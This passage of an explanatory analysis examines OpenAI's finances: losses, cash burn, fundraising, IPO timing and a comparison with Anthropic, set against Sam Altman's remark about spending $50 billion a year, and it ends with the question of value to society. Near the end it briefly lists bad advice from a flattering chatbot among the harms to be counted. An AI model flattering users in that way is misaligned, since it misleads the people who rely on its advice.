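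Coder Radio, a podcast for software developers, was more critical. In the notes for its episode of 8 May, *Whatever It Takes* (Jupiter Broadcasting, 2024), it described Altman as being on a "spending spree" and promised to discuss the incentives "pumping up a giant AI bubble". The notes linked to the remark in the same fused wording, and to a report that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet had together spent more than $32 billion on data centres and other capital costs in the first quarter. That is an average of about $43 billion a year for each company, so $50 billion was not an absurd sum for a technology giant. But Alphabet's Google could draw on tens of billions in yearly profit and about $100 billion in cash, as Axios pointed out that October, while OpenAI had to keep raising money.

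The remark also reached an audience that already associated Altman with enormous sums. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, had reported that he wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand global production of AI chips. Under the reported plan, OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power companies would build the factories together. According to *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024), the higher figure was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. It would also have covered losses of $50 billion a year for 140 years, though the money was meant for a whole industry, not OpenAI's own losses.

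Sam Lessin, an investor and former Facebook executive, called the plan "showmanship" and a sign of "absurdist capitalism". Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face warned about the water and rare minerals it would consume. Altman replied on X that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts about why the effort would fail. The AI critic Gary Marcus answered on Substack the same day. In *An Open Letter to Sam Altman*, he asked whether $7 trillion would serve humanity as well as it served OpenAI, and "How certain of that bet can we be?" Marcus asked about harm and the probability of success more than two months before the Stanford interview, in which Altman mentioned neither.

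Altman was more willing to talk about revenue by November 2025, when OpenAI's finances came up in another interview. Fortune (2025) reported that he predicted steep growth from ChatGPT and a new consumer device business. But he also said "enough", and that plenty of people would love to buy OpenAI shares. This addressed the second condition, because as long as investors were eager to buy, OpenAI could pay its bills before its business earned enough to cover them.

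## What OpenAI has spent since, measured against Altman's two conditions

When Altman spoke at Stanford, $50 billion a year was more than 70 times what OpenAI was burning. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI has enough cash to pay its bills through 2027 if its forecasts hold, though investors have become harder to persuade. Nobody has yet shown that OpenAI creates far more value for society than it spends.

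### Three measures of the same losses

In 2025 OpenAI lost $8 billion, $21 billion or $39 billion, depending on what one counts. The technology writer Ed Zitron published figures from the company's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. The quarterly figures for 2026 come from documents and briefings for investors, as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026) and Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

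| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7 | 8.78 | 5.09 | 0.34 (first half only) |
| 2025 | 13.07 | 20.92 | 38.53 | about 8 |
| 2026, first quarter | 5.7 | – | – | 3.7 |
| 2026, second quarter | 6.7 | 10.1 (adjusted) | – | – |
| 2026, third quarter | 10 | 10.9 (adjusted) | – | – |
| 2026, forecast | 35 | – | – | 45 |
| 2027, forecast | 105 | – | – | 40 |

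The operating loss, the amount by which running costs exceed revenue, is the best guide to the business itself. In 2025 OpenAI's running costs were $34 billion, and it spent more than half of that, $19.18 billion, on research and development.

The net loss for 2025 is much less useful, because it includes a $41.55 billion non-cash charge. Before OpenAI changed its corporate structure, some investors held rights that they could convert into shares, and accountants can treat such rights as a debt. When investors valued OpenAI more highly, the debt grew, and the increase counted as a loss. The total net loss was $60.35 billion. OpenAI assigned $21.82 billion of it to other holders of stakes in its businesses, which left $38.53 billion.

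A similar assignment made the net loss for 2024 smaller than the operating loss. Zitron's headline, that losses grew nearly eightfold, is based on the two net losses. The operating loss grew 2.4-fold, while revenue grew 3.5-fold.

Altman was talking about cash burn, and *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI burned only about $8 billion in 2025. That is $13 billion less than its operating loss. *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for Epoch AI (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), reports that OpenAI awarded its staff $6 billion in shares that year, which explains almost half of the difference. Unpaid bills may explain some of the rest, since OpenAI ended the year owing Microsoft $3.64 billion.

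OpenAI's adjusted operating losses for the second and third quarters of 2026 total $21 billion, or $42 billion at a yearly rate. That is close to Altman's top figure, but it is not cash burn. It excludes stock-based pay, which would bring the third-quarter loss to $13.5 billion. It also spreads the cost of equipment over the years of use, while cash burn counts the cost when OpenAI pays it.

In 2025, OpenAI's cash burn was less than half of its operating loss, but it now seems to be larger than the loss. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the forecast of $45 billion for the year leaves about $41 billion for the remaining three quarters, or almost $14 billion each. *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026) attributes the overrun to infrastructure, a custom chip called Jalapeno, a planned consumer device and tougher competition.

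The overrun is smaller over two years. *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (史, 2026) reports that early in 2026 OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion that year and $57 billion the next. That totals $82 billion, compared with $85 billion in the new forecast. OpenAI may have brought spending forward, or it may be counting on higher revenue in 2027 to cover higher costs.

In July 2026 OpenAI showed investors a plan to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to a Financial Times report repeated in Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. That averages about $56 billion a year, which is more than the figure Altman gave.

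### Paying the bills

Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). A single funding round in early 2026 raised $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (2026).

At the end of September OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash. If it burns $14 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, it will have about $46 billion left without raising more money. But the 2027 figure depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn $75 billion that year and end 2027 with about $11 billion. It could cut some costs in time, since fewer customers need less computing power, but it has already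 promised to pay for a lot of its capacity.

Those promises are very large, and the totals are hard to compare. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI expected to put $1.4 trillion into AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2033. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, later gave investors a figure of $600 billion. This was not necessarily a retreat, because, as 史 points out, the lower figure covered only computing and stopped at 2030. The July presentation raised the computing figure to $856 billion but projected a smaller cash burn than before (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). For both to happen, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by more than the extra spending.

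Altman said "enough" to Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital had invested in OpenAI, in a November 2025 interview. Gerstner had asked how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied that revenue was "well more" than $13 billion and added, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer".

Gerstner's number was right. OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion. Altman may have been thinking of current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, which passed $20 billion by the end of the year. His offer to find a buyer was a better answer, at least for a while, since the $122 billion funding round followed within months.

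Investors have since become choosier. In September 2026 OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was asking for no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had secured $11 billion, Ehsan reported. Some existing backers had questioned the valuation and the way OpenAI presented its annualised figures. The new valuation is still far above the one from the spring, so OpenAI can still raise money, but it is struggling to get the terms it wants.

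OpenAI could also sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially for a US listing by early June 2026, and a source told Reuters that the listing could come as early as September. Later that month, Altman was reported to be holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September, Altman gave Fortune another reason for waiting, saying that going public then would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety" and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. OpenAI now aims to list in the first half of 2027, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

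Advertising is the most obvious new source of revenue, because most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that adverts could bring in between $2 billion and $15 billion a year without any growth in users. Even the top of that range would cover only a third of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. According to Zitron's *The OpenAI Bubble*, OpenAI forecast $102 billion from adverts in 2030, while the research firm eMarketer expected the entire chatbot advertising market to reach $5.41 billion that year. Forecasts for such a young market are unreliable, but a 19-fold difference suggests that investors should be wary of any plan that relies on the higher one.

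### Whether the business can sustain itself

In *The OpenAI Bubble*, written in July 2026, Zitron argued that OpenAI had nearly exhausted its sources of capital while owing $748 billion in future payments to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Only about 5% of its 900 million weekly users paid, and the rest cost money to serve. He concluded, "At some point, OpenAI will simply run out of money", and expected the crisis in 2027.

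One of his numbers is misleading. He wrote that OpenAI intended to "burn" more than $852 billion by the end of 2030, three times the $278 billion in the July presentation. His figure is close to the plan's total for computing, so he seems to have counted spending before subtracting revenue. The share of users who pay has also risen since he wrote. OpenAI told the Financial Times in the autumn that it had 1.2 billion weekly users and almost 100 million paying ones, or about 8%.

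The best reply to Zitron comes from the accounts he published. Cost of revenue, which is mostly the computing power that OpenAI uses to serve customers, was $2.65 billion in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025. Subtracting it from revenue gives the gross margin:

- 2024: (3.7 − 2.65) / 3.7 = 28%
- 2025: (13.07 − 7.5) / 13.07 = 43%

OpenAI kept 43 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 28 cents. If that continues, growth will eventually help pay for research.

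But sales and marketing costs rose fivefold over the same year, from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion. Subtracting those costs as well leaves a margin of about −2% in 2024 and −1% in 2025, so the increase offset nearly all of the gain.

Sevilla and colleagues even report that the gross margin fell, from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. They worked from press reports before the audited accounts came out, so the accounts should be more reliable on the totals. The two sets of figures may also divide costs differently. Epoch's analysts suspect that OpenAI counted the cost of serving free users as marketing for part of 2025, which would raise the reported gross margin without reducing total costs.

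They also asked whether GPT-5 earned back what it cost to develop. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months, from August to December 2025. The company's revenue in that time was about $6 billion, and serving users cost about $4 billion, which left $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate GPT-5 would have needed ten months to pay for itself, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three.

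Sevilla and colleagues admit that the choice of four months of research is arbitrary, and some of that work will also help later models. They compare a leading model to infrastructure that loses value very quickly, but still think AI companies could become profitable if models stay useful for longer or revenue keeps growing. Altman's argument at Stanford has the same weakness as GPT-5's finances, because each model has to earn back its cost before a more expensive one replaces it.

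Anthropic's results show that a leading AI developer can get much closer to breaking even than OpenAI has. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 cents for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI's operating loss, including pay in shares, was $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic also took in $2.6 billion more cash than it paid out, according to 杨.

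Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as Dina notes. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison. It shouldn't explain the gap of almost $13 billion between the two companies' operating losses, though, because a company that counts the partner's share as revenue also has to count it as a cost.

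Anthropic's good quarter weakens Altman's suggestion that spending on this scale simply comes with building AGI, though one quarter does not prove that Anthropic has a lasting business, and it too plans to borrow to pay for growth. Some of OpenAI's losses come from its own choices, such as giving ChatGPT free to hundreds of millions of people and developing its own hardware. Altman could argue that free access is good for society, and he may well be right, but investors have noticed the difference. An investor with shares in both companies told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

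### Who pays if OpenAI cannot

Friar said in a November 2025 interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for financing chips. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did "not have or want" government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Altman the following January because she feared that taxpayers would end up paying.

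Warren was not satisfied, and pointed out that Altman had not ruled out loans and guarantees for the AI industry as a whole, from which OpenAI would benefit. In October 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, and to offer grants, loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers. So OpenAI has clearly sought public money for its industry, but Warren's letter has much better evidence that it asked for a subsidy than that it asked for a rescue.

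She also calculated that OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in commitments could exceed its revenue by up to $300 billion. She assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, or $1.1 trillion in all. Her calculation leaves out revenue before 2028, which makes the gap too large, and all of OpenAI's other costs, which makes it too small. OpenAI now expects its revenue to pass $100 billion in 2027, a year earlier than she assumed.

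Her concern about debt is stronger. OpenAI's partners have borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, which means that companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, and their lenders, bear much of the risk. If OpenAI stopped paying, those companies would be in trouble first, and a government worried about the wider economy might feel it had to help them.

### Value to society

The best evidence that OpenAI creates value is that 1.2 billion people use its products each week. With that many users, the condition is easier to meet than the company's spending suggests. If each user gained about $38 a year beyond what they pay, the total would match the $45 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. Altman promised "way more" than that. Ten times as much would be $375 a year per user, which is plausible for someone who relies on ChatGPT at work but much less plausible for someone who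 asks it for a recipe.

User counts don't measure how much people gain from a product, so economists have tried to measure this by asking people how much money they would want for giving it up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method in 2025 and estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024. That is almost eight times OpenAI's total costs that year, but the estimate covers every company's AI tools, and people's answers may not match what they would do with real money.

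The evidence from workplaces is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support staff an assistant built on an early OpenAI model. The staff solved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in Danish records that chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or hours, even in jobs that seemed well suited to them. A tool can help with one task without changing much for a whole firm. Both studies predate the models OpenAI sells now, and national productivity figures show no clear effect yet.

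None of this compares total value with total cost. Total value would have to subtract harms, such as bad advice from a flattering chatbot or an illustrator's lost income, and nobody has put a reliable price on those. It would also have to include only what OpenAI's products offer beyond the next best, because most ChatGPT users could switch to Claude or Gemini within minutes if ChatGPT disappeared. That difference was probably larger in 2022, when ChatGPT introduced many people to this kind of AI, than it is now.

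Timing also makes the comparison harder. Some of OpenAI's research spending in 2025 went to models the public had not yet used, so their costs appeared in the accounts before they had benefited anyone outside the company.
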